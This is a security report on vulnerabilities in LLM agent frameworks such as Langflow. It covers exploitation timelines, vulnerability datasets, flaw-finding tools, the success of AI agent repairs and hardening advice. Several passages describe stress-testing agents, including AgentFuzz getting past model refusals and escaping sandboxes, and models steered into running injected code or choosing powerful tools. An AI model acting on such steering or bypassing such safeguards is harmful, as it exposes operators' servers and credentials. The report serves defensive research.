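Some servers that responded gave only partial access. Three quarters of the sampled Ollama servers listed their models to anyone who asked, and 57 per cent responded to requests to generate text, but only 28 per cent responded on the endpoint for deleting a model.

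### Langflow servers in 2026

In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Censys had counted about 7,000 Langflow servers on the public internet, most of them in North America. Later that summer, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck wrote in *Same Target, Different Playbooks* that their company could see "hundreds" of active Langflow servers that were still vulnerable.

These figures come from different companies and different months, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable rate. They do suggest that most visible Langflow servers were not open to the attacks VulnCheck checked for. But any count of vulnerable servers covers only the flaws known to the people counting, so the picture can change in a day. The flaws IBM disclosed in October affected even a version released only six days earlier.

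The Censys count also leaves out Flowise, n8n and similar tools, as well as Langflow servers on private networks. A hostile web page can still reach those private servers through an employee's browser. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told The Stack that most companies have no idea how many of these tools they are running. He said a developer will put a server on a public address to show a demo, and nobody is responsible for patching it. Such servers come and go, so a single scan will miss some.

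### From disclosure to the first attack

Attackers can start using a new flaw within a day. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports Sysdig's timings for CVE-2026-33017, the flaw in Langflow's endpoint for public flows. Attackers began scanning for vulnerable servers about 20 hours after the advisory came out on 17 March 2026, were exploiting the flaw within 21 hours, and started collecting settings files and databases after 24. Nobody had published exploit code by then. The security company Endor Labs believes the attackers worked out the method from the advisory.

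A flaw in PraisonAI, another agent framework, reportedly drew an even faster reaction. SecureW2's *The May 2026 AI Agent Framework RCE Wave* reports that a Sysdig honeypot recorded a scanner probing the vulnerable endpoint 3 hours and 44 minutes after disclosure. The article's introduction describes a flaw "exploited in under four hours", but a probe may only check whether a server is vulnerable. The recording is good evidence that someone was looking for PraisonAI servers that quickly, but it doesn't show that anyone had broken into one.

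Attacks on CVE-2025-3248, the flaw in the code-checking endpoint, followed the public explanation of the flaw rather than the patch. Ullrich (2025), in *Exploit Attempts for Recent Langflow AI Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248)*, notes that Langflow had released the fix about two weeks before 12 April 2025. The release notes described it only as "auth current user on code validation", so few readers would have guessed how serious the flaw was. Horizon3 published a detailed account of the flaw on 9 April. The first request reached the honeypots that Ullrich monitors the next day, and many more had arrived by 12 April. Users who had already installed the release as a routine update were protected against this flaw.

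Other flaws went unused for months. CVE-2026-33497 lets anyone read files on a Langflow server, including the key that signs login tokens. An attacker with that key can log in as an administrator. The advisory of 20 March 2026 included a one-line demonstration, but according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), little happened until July, when someone added a test for the flaw to a public scanning tool. CrowdSec's sensors recorded their first attempt on 19 August. The Zero Day Initiative published CVE-2026-0768 in January 2026 without a fix, and Arghire reported attacks on 1 September. None of these flaws needed an account, and neither did CVE-2026-33017, so it is not obvious why attackers took up that one at once and left the other two alone for so long.

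Attackers also keep using old flaws. Reiter and colleagues watched an attacker break into a VulnCheck honeypot through CVE-2025-3248 in April 2026. Intruder reproduces social media posts from November 2026 about another attack on a VulnCheck honeypot through the same flaw, which CISA had added to the KEV catalogue 18 months earlier. Attackers lose almost nothing by trying an old flaw, so these attacks do not mean that many real servers still run such an old version.

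The table gives the main dates for nine Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited. Several exploitation dates are the days VulnCheck added the flaws to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities, so the attacks may have begun earlier.

| Flaw | Disclosed | Fixed in | Earliest reported exploitation | Added to KEV by 30 October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | 1.3.0 | 10 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | Intruder, Ullrich |
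| CVE-2025-34291 | 5 December 2025 | After 1.6.9 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | Adlam, Reiter and colleagues |
| CVE-2026-0768 | January 2026 | None when published | By 1 September 2026 | No | Zero Day Initiative, Arghire |
| CVE-2026-0770 | By February 2026 | After 1.7.3 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Resecurity, Reiter and colleagues |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 1.8.2 or 1.9.0 (sources differ) | About 21 hours after disclosure | 25 March 2026 | Techzine, Reiter and colleagues |
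| CVE-2026-33497 | 20 March 2026 | 1.7.1 | 11 August 2026 | No | CrowdSec, Reiter and colleagues |
| CVE-2026-5027 | 27 March 2026 | 1.9.0 | 20 May 2026 | No | The Hacker News, Reiter and colleagues |
| CVE-2026-55255 | By June 2026 | 1.9.1 | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | Reiter and colleagues |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 2 or 17 July 2026 (sources differ) | 1.10.1 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | IBM, SecurityWeek |

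### Why honeypot sightings and the KEV catalogue differ

Six Langflow flaws were in the KEV catalogue on 30 October 2026, the latest being CVE-2026-9198, according to The Hacker News. These are the six with KEV dates in the table. In early September, CISA also added exploited flaws in other AI infrastructure, including LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

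By 11 August, VulnCheck's longer list included 12 Langflow flaws, 11 of them added in 2026. CISA had listed six of the 12, each between 0 and 157 days after VulnCheck did. A defender who waited for CISA to list CVE-2026-0770 would have acted more than five months after VulnCheck reported that it was being exploited.

Part of the reason is that the two lists rely on different evidence. A honeypot records that somebody sent an attack. If it runs the real software, as VulnCheck's do, it can also show that the attack works. VulnCheck counted more than 15,000 successful attempts on its Langflow honeypots through three flaws, but no company lost anything in those attacks, and one attacker can make many attempts. CISA looks for evidence of real-world attacks.

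CISA's rule that a flaw must have a clear remedy might explain why CVE-2026-0768 is missing, since its advisory offered no fix. The rule does not explain the absence of CVE-2026-5027, which has a fix and which attackers have successfully exploited on honeypots. A week after the first reports of exploitation, The Stack noted that this flaw was missing, and CISA had still not added it by the end of October.

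Honeypot operators also disagree about when attacks began. VulnCheck listed CVE-2026-0770 as exploited on 14 February, but Aviatrix dates the first observed attempts to 27 June. CrowdSec saw its first attempt on CVE-2026-33497 eight days after VulnCheck listed the flaw. A sensor network records only traffic that reaches its own machines, and it detects an attack only once someone has written a rule for it. CrowdSec released its rule for CVE-2026-33497 on 3 August.

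Counts of attackers are just as uncertain. CrowdSec recorded matching requests from 275 addresses in the second half of August. It cannot confirm that any of these attempts succeeded, and it warns that one person renting cloud machines can use many addresses. Most of the addresses it had on file for this flaw belonged to one Amazon cloud region in Dublin.

An intruder broke into one of VulnCheck's Langflow honeypots through CVE-2026-5027 on 20 May. According to its timeline, VulnCheck investigated on 8 June, nearly three weeks later, and listed the flaw as exploited the same day. A company without a team watching the server could easily take longer to notice an attack.

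The KEV catalogue is therefore a poor early warning for these products. VPN Central's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours* cites a Rapid7 finding that the median time from a flaw's publication to its KEV listing had fallen from 8.5 days to 5 over the past year. None of the Langflow flaws with a known publication date was listed within five days. The fastest listing, for CVE-2026-33017, took eight days, and attackers had been exploiting the flaw for a week by then.

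CISA has shortened the time it gives federal agencies to deal with such vulnerabilities. It allowed three weeks for CVE-2025-3248 and two weeks for CVE-2026-33017. For CVE-2026-9198, NIST's *CVE-2026-9198 Detail* shows a deadline of 7 August, three days after the listing.

### Monthly patching against a 20-hour attack

Many organisations install updates on a fixed schedule. An operator who patches every 30 days waits between 0 and 720 hours to install a fix, and 360 hours on average, if the fix is available as soon as the flaw becomes public and disclosure is equally likely at any point in the cycle.

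For CVE-2026-33017, scanning began about 20 hours after disclosure. An operator who patches every 30 days would have patched before then only if the next patching day fell within those 20 hours, a chance of 20 ÷ 720, or about 3 per cent. Weekly patching lowers the mean wait for a patch to 84 hours and raises the chance to 12 per cent. Daily patching lowers the wait to 12 hours and raises the chance to 83 per cent.

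Sysdig's 20 hours is the time until the first suspicious request reached any of its honeypots. The first such request to a particular server would usually come later, so a server patched monthly does not necessarily have a 97 per cent chance of being attacked. Suppose Sysdig had ten honeypots and attackers found each of them independently, at the same steady rate. The first attack on any of the ten would then take, on average, a tenth as long as the first attack on a particular one, so 20 hours for the group would correspond to about 200 hours for a single server. In practice, attackers may work through a list of every known Langflow server in one day, which would bring the two figures much closer together.

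The risk also depends on how the server is set up. Attackers cannot scan a server that is unreachable from the internet, and CVE-2026-33017 worked only if the operator had published a flow or left automatic login on.

VulnCheck's honeypot offers a more direct measurement. The company put an old version of Langflow online on 12 May with automatic login turned on, and an intruder had control of it less than eight days later. But this is a single server, and VulnCheck wrote about it because someone had attacked it. To estimate how likely an ordinary server is to be attacked, researchers would need to follow many servers, including those that nobody attacked.

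Attacks on CVE-2026-33017 also began unusually soon after disclosure. Monthly patching would have been enough for CVE-2026-33497, because the fixed version was already out when the advisory appeared and the first attack attempts came five months later. Operators cannot tell on the day a flaw is disclosed how soon attacks will begin.

### When the vendor is slow

The calculation assumes that a fix exists on the day a flaw becomes public, but Langflow's users have not always had one. Tenable tried to contact Langflow's maintainers about the file-upload flaw, CVE-2026-5027, three times in January and February 2026, according to The Hacker News. It published the flaw on 27 March. Langflow released version 1.9.0, which contains the fix, on 15 April, so the flaw was public for 19 days before users could install a release that fixed it.

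The maintainers released a fix about three months after Tenable first tried to contact them. The Stack wrote that they took six months to acknowledge the flaw and release a fix, which is too long for the fix but closer to the truth for the acknowledgement. When The Hacker News reported the first attacks in June, it had to ask Tenable whether a patch existed, and learned that the maintainer had confirmed the fix in 1.9.0.

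CVE-2026-33017 may have had a similar gap. CISA gave federal agencies until 8 April to address it, a week before version 1.9.0 came out. If 1.9.0 was the first release with a complete fix, agencies could have met the deadline only by restricting access to the endpoint or taking Langflow offline.

Servers can stay exposed after a fix is released if the vulnerability is acknowledged late. Version 1.9.0, which fixed CVE-2026-5027, had been out for five weeks when the intruder broke into VulnCheck's honeypot on 20 May. Operators who installed every new release would have been protected by then, but those who updated only when a security notice named a fixed version could still have been running the vulnerable code.

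## What kinds of flaw are reported, and how well tools find and repair them

Langflow accounts for many of the flaws described so far, partly because attackers have concentrated on it. Researchers have collected and sorted large numbers of vulnerability records to find out which kinds of flaw are common in LLM software generally. Ma and colleagues compiled one such dataset, LiLCVE, for their 2026 paper on LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, which attackers can exploit only through a model.

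### Sorting 2,888 vulnerability records

The researchers narrowed the records down in five steps.

1. They took the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. The components range from agent frameworks to web servers and general data science libraries.
2. They searched three public databases for records that name one of these components as the affected product, which gave 3,790 records.
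3. They merged records of the same flaw, leaving 2,888.
4. They read the descriptions, demonstrations and patches to work out whether each attack needs a model. One person could check about 100 records a day.
5. They kept flaws that they could reproduce reliably, and built a test environment for each one.

The final dataset contains 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 75 ecosystem vulnerabilities, which need no model. The researchers left out most of the records, so the ratio is not evidence of how common each kind is.

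The 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities fall into five categories.

| What goes wrong | Flaws |
|---|---|
| A program runs code that the model wrote | 20 |
| A database runs a query that the model wrote | 7 |
| The model chooses a powerful tool, or fills in its parameters, in a way that suits the attacker | 7 |
| An application displays the model's output unsafely, for instance as a web page containing a script | 4 |
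| Another part of the program, such as a parser, handles the model's output unsafely | 3 |

Most of these are injection flaws. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found much the same in 295 GitHub security advisories. Advisories classify flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. Code injection was the most frequent type, appearing 24 times, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. The study found no type of coding mistake specific to LLMs. This is partly because a CWE label describes the faulty code, and passing untrusted text to Python's `exec` is the same mistake whether the text came from a model or a web form.

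### How severe the flaws are

Of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, 21 (51.2 per cent) have a critical severity score. Ma and colleagues conclude that these flaws are more severe than those in the two comparison groups. Their abstract gives gaps of 15.5 and 30.3 percentage points, but the main text gives 28.8 and 35.1. Both pairs of figures support this conclusion, but a reader cannot tell which pair is correct.

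The share of critical flaws is also uncertain because the sample is small. Even if the 41 flaws were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 36 to 66 per cent.

The high share of critical flaws may reflect what the flaws let an attacker do more than the model's role in them. Nearly half involve running code, which usually gets a high score no matter who or what wrote the code. The scores also depend on judgement. LangChain's serialisation flaw, for example, is rated critical in one database but not in another. With only 41 flaws, reclassifying one changes the critical share by more than two percentage points.

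### What the sample leaves out

Huntr's list reflects the projects that bounty hunters examine, which may not be the ones companies use most. Keeping only reproducible flaws also favours flaws that have a clear report and an old version that still installs.

Many security problems never receive a CVE. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected about 2.2 million developer discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub and used a trained classifier to identify 312,868 about security. The number of security discussions grew much faster than the number of CVE reports, but it is not a count of vulnerabilities, because several posts can discuss the same problem and the researchers' definition of a security issue includes accidents as well as attacks.

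The proportion of flaws that need a model depends on which software researchers include and how they define a model's involvement. An earlier version of the LiLCVE paper also counted flaws where the model was the entry point or the target of the attack. It identified 205 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, or 7 per cent of the 2,888 records.

Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, listed the libraries that 3,859 Hugging Face applications depend on, directly or indirectly, and found 1,229 known flaws in them. According to the LiLCVE paper, which shares several authors with this one, only 11 of those flaws (less than 1 per cent) needed a model to act.

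This low figure is unsurprising, because LLM applications contain a lot of ordinary software. Pillow, an image-processing library unrelated to language models, had the most critical flaws, with 36, followed by LangChain with 24. Of the 1,144 flaws with severity scores, 18 per cent were critical, a much smaller share than in LiLCVE.

About half of the applications depended on at least one library with a known flaw. Not all of these applications were exploitable, since an application may never use the faulty part of a library. Fixed versions existed for 1,152 of the 1,229 flaws, so updating would have removed most of them.

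### Finding flaws by reading code

Few academic papers focus on the point where a model's output turns into an action. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds dealt mainly with attacks on what the model reads, such as prompt injection, and only four (4.7 per cent) dealt mainly with tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escape. The categories overlap, since a paper on prompt injection may also discuss what the injected text makes an agent do.

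One way to find flaws automatically is static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Agent Audit, the scanner by Zhang and colleagues, checks Python code as follows:

1. It marks where untrusted data can enter a function, for instance through the function's parameters, a model's reply or a web request.
2. It traces how the data moves through the function.
3. It looks for code that makes the data safer, such as a parameterised query, and lowers its confidence in a warning if it finds any.
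4. It checks whether the data can reach a sink, such as Python's `eval` function or a database query.
5. It ranks the warnings, with extra weight for functions that the developer has offered to the model as tools.

The scanner checked 22,000 lines of code in less than a second, fast enough to run after every change. On a test set of 42 flaws, it found 40 and raised six false alarms. The general-purpose scanners Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11, with no false alarms. But Zhang and colleagues designed the test set themselves, and more than half of its flaws are exposed credentials or insecure MCP settings, the second of which general scanners are not built to check.

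Agent Audit's main weakness is that it follows data only within a single function. If one function receives a model's reply and passes it to another that runs it, the scanner can miss the connection. It also checks JavaScript and TypeScript only by searching for text patterns, so it is less suitable for software such as Flowise.

### Fuzzing from prompts towards sinks

Fuzzing tests a program by giving it many generated inputs and watching for failures. Traditional fuzzers make small random changes to data, which doesn't work well on an agent because random characters are unlikely to make a model choose a particular tool. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, therefore used a language model to write and revise the inputs. Their program, AgentFuzz, works like this:

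1. It finds the sinks in an agent's code and traces backwards to see which functions lead to each one.
2. A model reads the names of those functions and writes a request that should make the agent use them. For a function called "calculator", it might ask the agent to do a sum.
3. AgentFuzz sends the request to the running agent, records which functions run, and scores how close the request came to the sink.
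4. It revises the most promising requests. It may reword one so that the agent picks a different tool, or change the data in it to satisfy a condition in the code.
5. When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether the sink receives it.

The researchers ran AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agent applications, which contained 828 sinks. It found 34 previously unknown flaws, three of them in Langflow, and took about two hours of computing time per flaw. The researchers confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit all 34. For 14 of them, they had to get past the model's refusals or the developer's instructions to reject dangerous requests, and for five they had to escape a sandbox.

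The paper's claim that AgentFuzz finds 97 per cent of flaws is based on 35 known flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found itself. The researchers also reviewed 83 sinks that AgentFuzz had not reported as vulnerable and found that one was. At that rate, all the unreported sinks would contain roughly ten flaws, though one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

AgentFuzz looks for attacks that work with a single prompt, and the flaw it missed required two messages. The agent stored the attacker's text after the first message and passed it to a sink only after the second.

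Later fuzzers look for other kinds of flaw. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) targets flaws that involve several tools. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a fuzzer for flaws that let requests exhaust an agent's resources, and reports 36 of them in 16 of 20 agents.

### Testing paths in a running agent

AgentLens, which Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *AGENTLENS*, combines code analysis with tests that can last several messages:

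1. It maps the agent's components, such as its tools and memory, and how they pass data to one another.
2. It marks possible weaknesses on the map, using public vulnerability reports and a model's review of the code. It also marks protections, such as input checks and requests for human approval.
3. It looks for paths from places where an outsider can supply text, such as a prompt or an uploaded file, to dangerous operations. It then removes duplicate paths.
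4. A model writes a test input for each path and builds a conversation of up to five turns around it, so that the agent reaches the right step of a plausible task.
5. AgentLens runs the conversation with the agent's protections switched on, and checks whether the agent did something it should not have.

AgentLens tested 70 paths in five coding agents and confirmed 44 flaws, taking an average of 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the flaws have CVEs. Lv and colleagues also tested AgentLens on 20 known flaws in another agent, OpenClaw, and it found 15. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that AgentLens used, found at most two of the 20 on its own. The model may have learned about some of these flaws in training, but that cannot explain the difference, because the model was the same with and without AgentLens.

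Some of the 44 vulnerabilities are less serious than they might sound. One makes Aider, a coding agent, send a request to a cloud provider's metadata address. But in the researchers' test, the user told Aider to fetch that address, and Aider asks for confirmation before it fetches anything. In another, a project's coding guidelines led Aider to write insecure database code, which a developer might still catch during review.

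### The comparison on Langflow

Lv and colleagues compared the three tools on Langflow and Aider, counting only flaws that they could confirm by hand.

| Tool | Method | Confirmed in Langflow | Confirmed in Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLens | Path-based testing | 11 | 8 |
| AgentFuzz | Fuzzing | 3 | 0 |
| Agent Audit | Static analysis | 0 | 3 |

AgentLens did best on both, but its own developers ran the comparison and decided which findings were real. They also did not state which version of Langflow they tested. Langflow's developers fixed many flaws during 2025 and 2026, so other researchers would need the version number to check the result.

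Despite its zero, Agent Audit did issue warnings. For example, it flagged dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials, but the researchers found them harmless. A scanner that warns about risky code will do badly when only working attacks count, although its warnings might still help a developer writing that code. AgentFuzz is at a disadvantage because AgentLens's longer conversations can reach flaws that a single prompt cannot.

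The three tools are useful at different stages. A developer can run static analysis on every change because it is fast and does not need a working agent. Fuzzing and path-based testing take longer and require a test installation, but they give the developer a reproducible attack.

These results are not evidence that a Langflow server is safe from the attacks seen so far. AgentFuzz starts from prompts, so it would not test the code-checking endpoint or the cookie settings that attackers have exploited without involving a model. Operators who test only what the model can do would also miss these flaws.

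### How often AI agents repair the flaws

Several of Langflow's security fixes left attackers another way in. Ma and colleagues used LiLCVE to test whether AI agents could write better fixes. They tested all 20 combinations of five repair programs (OpenHands, SWE-agent, Aider, AutoCodeRover and Agentless) and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5).

Each combination received the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, and had to produce a patch. A patch succeeded only if the software still built, every test attack failed and the normal features still worked. The test attacks used prewritten malicious model output, so they measured whether the surrounding code handled that output safely, not whether a model would produce it.

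On average, the combinations repaired 25.8 per cent of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 36.6 per cent of the ecosystem vulnerabilities, but success rates differed widely between models. The table gives the results for OpenHands, which had the highest success rate on LLM-in-the-loop flaws.

| Model used with OpenHands | Ecosystem flaws repaired | LLM-in-the-loop flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
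| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.0% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.0% | 29.3% |

With GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenHands did almost as well on LLM-in-the-loop flaws as on ecosystem flaws. It repaired about seven times as many LLM-in-the-loop flaws as it did with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, and models released since the experiment would probably score higher.

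Repair rates also varied by type of flaw. OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 15 of the 20 flaws in which a program runs code written by a model, but only two of the seven involving database queries. Code execution often happens at one obvious place, such as a call to `eval`, so the agent can find where to make the change. Unsafe display of output was the hardest category to repair. It contained only four flaws, and 15 of the 20 combinations of agent and model repaired none of them.

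Ma and colleagues also report a success rate 15.5 percentage points lower than for conventional software. This comparison is much weaker because the conventional figure matches the average of seven published scores, six of which come from benchmarks of general software problems rather than security flaws.

It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the model's involvement. Before adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 42 per cent lower for LLM-in-the-loop flaws than for ecosystem flaws. Adjusting for a single factor, such as programming language or severity, made little difference, but adjusting for all the factors together reduced the gap to 22 per cent, a figure reported without a margin of error. The correct patches for LLM-in-the-loop flaws were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14, so these flaws may have been harder to repair simply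 because they needed larger changes.

### Why patches fail

Of the 469 failed attempts that produced a patch, 219 kept the software working but left at least one attack possible, and 120 stopped the attacks but broke a normal feature. Together these make up 72.3 per cent of the failed patches, and about half of all patches when successful ones are included.

One failed patch was for LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data. The flaw let a database query written by a model create files on the server with the SQL command ATTACH. The repair agent blocked queries that contained certain words, including "attach", but this also rejected harmless queries in which "attach" was part of a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a database feature that refuses the operation itself, however the query is worded.

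The agent also wrote a patch for ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface that displayed web code from a model's reply without cleaning it. The patch added cleaning to the usual message route, which stopped three versions of the attack, but messages already in a certain format took a different route and still reached the screen uncleaned. The developers' own fix cleans every message just before it is displayed.

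Both agents changed the code that handles the model's text instead of protecting the operation that makes the text dangerous. The developers of Langflow and Flowise have made the same mistake.

With GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenHands spent an average of about 50 cents for each successful repair of an LLM-in-the-loop flaw. Checking that a patch works is harder than generating it. Ma and colleagues could identify the bad patches because they had written several versions of each attack in advance. A maintainer who has only the project's ordinary tests would notice a broken feature, but could easily release a patch that leaves the attack possible.

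## Deploying a framework so that one flaw does limited damage

A patch may not fully prevent an attack, and attackers may exploit a flaw before a patch is available. Operators should therefore expect that an attacker will eventually run code on their framework server, and limit in advance what that attacker could do.

Most of the defences are not specific to AI. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to manage AI security within their existing security practices. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. Companies that connect agents to customer records or cloud accounts already exceed these limits, so they have more to lose if the other defences are missing.

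The guide suggests using the risk lists of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, to work out which attacks to prepare for. The guide warns that OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications focuses on weaknesses in LLMs and may miss attacks specific to agents, for which OWASP has a separate list.

### Before an intruder gets in

The first step is to find every installation, including experiments and old demos. An operator can search the company's cloud accounts for framework software and scan its own network for default ports, such as Langflow's 7860. Bills from model providers can also reveal a forgotten server that is still running up charges. These searches will probably miss some copies on laptops. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a register of agents, comparing it regularly with what is running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not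 on it. Refusing access gives developers a reason to register their projects, although it also slows down quick experiments.

The next step is to require a login by turning off automatic login, which blocks attacks such as CVE-2026-9198 but does not protect users from each other. According to an advisory reproduced by Corgea, Langflow once let any signed-in user read, change or delete everyone else's flows, including API keys stored in them as plain text (CVE-2026-34046). Langflow also lets strangers register accounts by default. These accounts stay inactive until a superuser approves them, but an operator could turn off approval without realising that registration is open.

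Langflow advises operators to put the server behind a reverse proxy, a separate server that receives every request first and can require its own login. That login protects even endpoints where Langflow's developers forgot to require one. But public chatbots must be exempt from it, and so must webhooks if the programs that call them cannot log in to the proxy. Attackers can still exploit a flaw in any endpoint that the proxy leaves open.

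Staff should reach the visual editor only through a private network, so that attackers cannot find it by scanning the public internet. This means a developer can no longer show a client a demo by sending a link. A hostile web page can still attack the editor through an employee's browser, so the operator should also replace Langflow's default CORS setting with a list of the exact websites that need access.

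Langflow recommends separate servers for building flows and for serving finished ones. Developers need wide access while they test, but a server that only answers customers' questions can have much stricter controls. An intruder on the public server then finds only the flows served there, not the developers' other work. However, developers have to export and redeploy a flow each time they change it.

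Langflow can run the serving copy without the visual editor, but it still accepts requests to log in and create API keys in this mode, so the proxy should forward only the requests that the application needs. The operator can also forbid custom components on this server. This setting blocks built-in components that run code too, so a flow that uses the CSV Agent would stop working. Langflow describes the setting as a beta feature and warns operators not to rely on it alone.

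In production mode, Langflow checks the server's configuration at startup and won't start if the checks on the database, file storage or encryption key fail. It only prints a warning if its MCP settings are unsafe, so a server that starts in production mode may still be insecure.

### Limiting what code can do on the machine

An intruder's code normally has the same permissions as the framework's process, so the framework should not run as an administrator. Langflow's official container images use an ordinary account. Operators who install Langflow another way should create a dedicated account that can access only the files Langflow needs.

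The Docker socket should never be available inside the framework's container, because anyone who can access it can control the host. Most Langflow servers work just as well without it. If an application needs to start containers, a separate service can do so and accept only a few fixed requests, but someone has to build and maintain that service.

Langflow's setup for production servers also makes the container's main file system read-only. This would hinder attackers who change the application's startup files, as they did in RAGFlow. Developers can no longer install a missing package on the running server and have to build a new image instead.

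Microsoft suggests preventing programs in temporary directories from running, because attackers often put their downloads there. This stops an ordinary program file from starting, but an intruder can still use Python, which the framework needs, to run a script in the same directory.

None of these measures hides the framework's own keys from code running in its process.

### Limiting outgoing connections

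By default, most servers can connect to any address on the internet. Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those to the model providers and other services the application uses. An intruder then has trouble downloading more software, and a program like JADEPUFFER's scheduled job cannot contact its operator.

Rules on outgoing connections do not stop an intruder from getting data out through the server's replies to outside requests. In the first attacks on Langflow's code-checking endpoint, the server returned a command's output in its error message. In Microsoft's Kestra case, the attackers put the data they had collected in Kestra's own data store, apparently to retrieve it through the application.

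Attackers can also hide data in DNS requests, which computers use to look up the address behind a domain name. They put the data in the name being looked up, and their DNS server records it. Operators therefore need to filter and log DNS requests as well as the connections that follow them.

A short list of allowed destinations works for a chatbot that uses one model and one database, but not for an agent that researches topics on the web, because nobody can list the sites in advance. One solution is to have the pages fetched by a separate service that holds no keys and cannot reach the internal network. The framework can then keep its short list.

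Internal connections need limits too. FlowFuse's *Kubernetes Hardening* explains that, by default, Kubernetes lets every application in a cluster connect to every other, so an intruder in one can attack the rest. Operators can write network policies that allow only the necessary connections. They have to update these policies whenever an application changes, and a missing rule can look like a fault in the application.

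Langflow's own checks stop many components from connecting to private addresses. These help when a user or a model supplies the address, but an intruder who runs Python directly bypasses them. Langflow also warns that some database clients discover more servers after the check, and recommends network controls to cover that gap.

On cloud machines, the metadata service is another internal service to block. According to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata*, all of Amazon's virtual machines can by default reach this service, which gives out temporary credentials for the machine's role. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) found that containers in ECS, one of Amazon's container services, can get them too. An attacker can then use these credentials to obtain the roles of other applications on the same machine.

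The newer version of the metadata service requires a program to request a token first, and a "hop limit" sets how many network steps the reply can travel. With a limit of 1, the reply can reach the machine but not a container with its own network. This also blocks containers that have a good reason to use the service. AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020) therefore announced a limit of 2 for machines in its managed Kubernetes service, and AWS's *IMDSv2* gives 2 as the default for Amazon Linux 2023.

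To keep containers from reaching the service, an operator has to lower the limit to 1 and turn off the older version, which needs no token. Containers that need cloud access must then get their own credentials another way. The limit doesn't block a container that shares the host's network, because the reply reaches it without an extra hop.

### Limiting what stolen credentials can do

Each application should have its own identity, with only the permissions it needs. Companies often share one key among several applications because it is easier to manage. If someone steals that key, the company has to replace it in every application at once and cannot tell from its logs which application leaked it.

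Langflow's own production guide is less strict than this. Its example sets a single API key for the server in an environment variable, and according to Langflow's description of that setting, anyone who uses the key has superuser privileges. A website that only needs to send questions to a chatbot would therefore have an administrator's key. Keys stored in Langflow's database have only the permissions of the user who created them, so they are better when several applications call the same server.

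Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a credential. In the May 2026 attack on an AWS account, a credential that expired after an hour would have blocked most of the intruder's four hours of attempts. An intruder who still controls the server can request a new one, so short lifetimes help most against someone who has copied a credential and left. They also require applications to renew their credentials automatically, and the applications stop working if the renewal fails.

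Microsoft recommends giving each team a virtual model key with a spending limit. The limit caps the bill from unauthorized use, but an intruder who spends the whole budget also locks out legitimate users. Giving each application its own key would confine that disruption to one application.

A secrets manager is a service that stores credentials and gives them to approved programs on request. It keeps credentials out of settings files and source code, records who requested each one, and makes them easier to replace. Microsoft and Clark recommend one for framework servers.

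A secrets manager helps much less once an intruder is running code in an approved program. The manager usually recognises a program by its machine's role or by a token the program holds, and the intruder can use either. If the framework is allowed to request every secret in the company, the intruder can request them all too.

The way an application receives a secret can also undo some of the benefit of storing it securely. Langflow's Kubernetes guide recommends keeping provider keys in Kubernetes' secret store, but the setup it describes copies them into the server's environment variables when the server starts. The keys are safer in storage, but an intruder on the running server can read them as easily as before.

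The operator should therefore allow each application to request only its own secrets, and set an alert for unusual requests, such as 20 passwords in a minute from a chatbot that normally requests two at startup. An LLM gateway can avoid the need for a secret in the application, because the framework never receives the provider's key. An intruder can still send requests through the gateway, however. The gateway is also a more valuable target, so it needs at least as much protection as the framework.

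### The same flaw on two servers

Suppose a retailer uses Langflow 1.8.1 to run a public chatbot that tells customers when their orders will arrive. That version contains CVE-2026-33017, the flaw in the endpoint for public flows. An attacker can run code on the server even though login is on, because the chatbot has to accept anonymous visitors.

In the first version of this example, the retailer has set up the server for convenience:

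- It holds all 30 of the company's flows, with 12 stored credentials.
- Its environment contains three secrets: a model provider key, the administrator password for five company databases, and Langflow's encryption key.
- Its cloud role can read and change 18 storage buckets (folders in Amazon's file storage) and read 25 secrets in the company's secrets manager.
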